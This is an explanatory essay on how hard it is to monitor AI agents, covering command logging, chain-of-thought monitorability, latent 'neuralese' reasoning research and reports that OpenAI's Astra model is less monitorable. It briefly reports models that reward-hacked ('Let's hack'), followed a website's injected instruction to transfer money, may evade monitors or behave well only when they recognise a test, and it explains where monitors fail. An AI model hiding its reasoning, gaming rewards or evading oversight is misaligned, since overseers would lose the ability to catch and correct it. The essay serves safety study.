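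A telephone keypad has twelve buttons but can reach almost any phone in the world. Similarly, the reach of an agent that runs code depends less on its tokens than on passwords, permissions and network settings, and people make mistakes with all three. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers still can't guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and that recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that agents sometimes don't. Even a model with no tools can write to people, and someone it persuades can do things the model has no output for.

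The fixed interface has a more modest benefit, which is that it helps with monitoring. An agent can issue commands only through its tokens, so a program can record every command and block some of them before they run. But the program has to recognize which commands are harmful, and these may look ordinary one at a time.

Heninger also believes that neural networks have a built-in limit, but draws the opposite conclusion about safety. In *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, Heninger says that a system can be dangerous without being creative, and would rather not live in a world with "optimized combinations of capable and terrible people from the past". This is the better inference, because most fraud and most computer break-ins use known methods. A system that combined such methods quickly, in thousands of copies, could do great harm without any new ideas. So even someone certain that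 networks only recombine has good reason to care about alignment.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write in words, so people can read much of their reasoning. In *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, Linch (2026) calls this an accidental safety benefit of a method that lets models reason for longer. Readable reasoning also lets a weaker but more trusted model check the work of a stronger one.

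*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why a model's chain of thought is informative. When a task requires a long enough series of dependent steps, a transformer has to pass intermediate results through its text. Models also learn to write from human language, so they normally use words with their ordinary meanings. They often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, even when they may not need to. Models that misbehaved have written "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

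The text is still an incomplete record, and Korbak and colleagues accept that the written reasoning could look harmless while the harmful reasoning stayed in the vectors. The text is probably most reliable when the model can't reach its answer without it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether small models needed their reasoning by cutting it short and making them answer. On two sets of logic problems, the models that reasoned in words needed 47 to 98 percent of their steps to settle on their final answers, which shows they were using the text.

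Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Rewards for correct final answers don't favor readable reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues warn that the reasoning could drift away from legible English as developers scale up this kind of training. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could be worse, because a model can earn that reward by leaving out whatever would look bad.

### Reasoning that stays in vectors

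If a model reasoned in vectors, it could work through long chains of steps without putting them into words, and researchers would have to decode the vectors to read those steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried this with small models that had six reasoning vectors each. They decoded each vector as if the model were about to write a token, and looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The two products and their sum, 30, 40 and 70, appeared in that order among the decoded tokens. When the models got arithmetic problems right, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete expected solution between 65 and 93 percent of the time.

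That is encouraging, but finding a number in a vector doesn't show that the model used it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that patterns researchers had attributed to reasoning in vectors also appear in similar models that don't feed their vectors back in, and even in untrained models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe partly guard against this by changing the question and checking whether the decoded numbers change to match. If Carmen solved nine sudokus, for example, the 40 should become 45. They could verify a chain of steps this way for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, and a monitor would be most useful when something has gone wrong.

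The models in this experiment had also learned from worked solutions, so it isn't surprising that their vectors followed familiar steps. Vectors shaped mainly by reinforcement learning might be much harder to decode. So far, reasoning in vectors has helped the small models little. On the logic problems, they nearly always gave the same answers without using their reasoning vectors. On arithmetic, models trained to reason in both words and vectors scored 3.5 to 29.3 percentage points higher when they used words.

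*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, September 2026) described a news report that OpenAI had built Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) objected that OpenAI itself had said better monitoring might have prevented an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

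OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and that the signs that it could evade monitors come largely from tests that told it to try. But the AI Security Institute also found in pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Reduced monitorability makes Astra's better record on safety restrictions harder to interpret, because researchers use a model's written reasoning to find out whether it behaved well only because it recognized a test.
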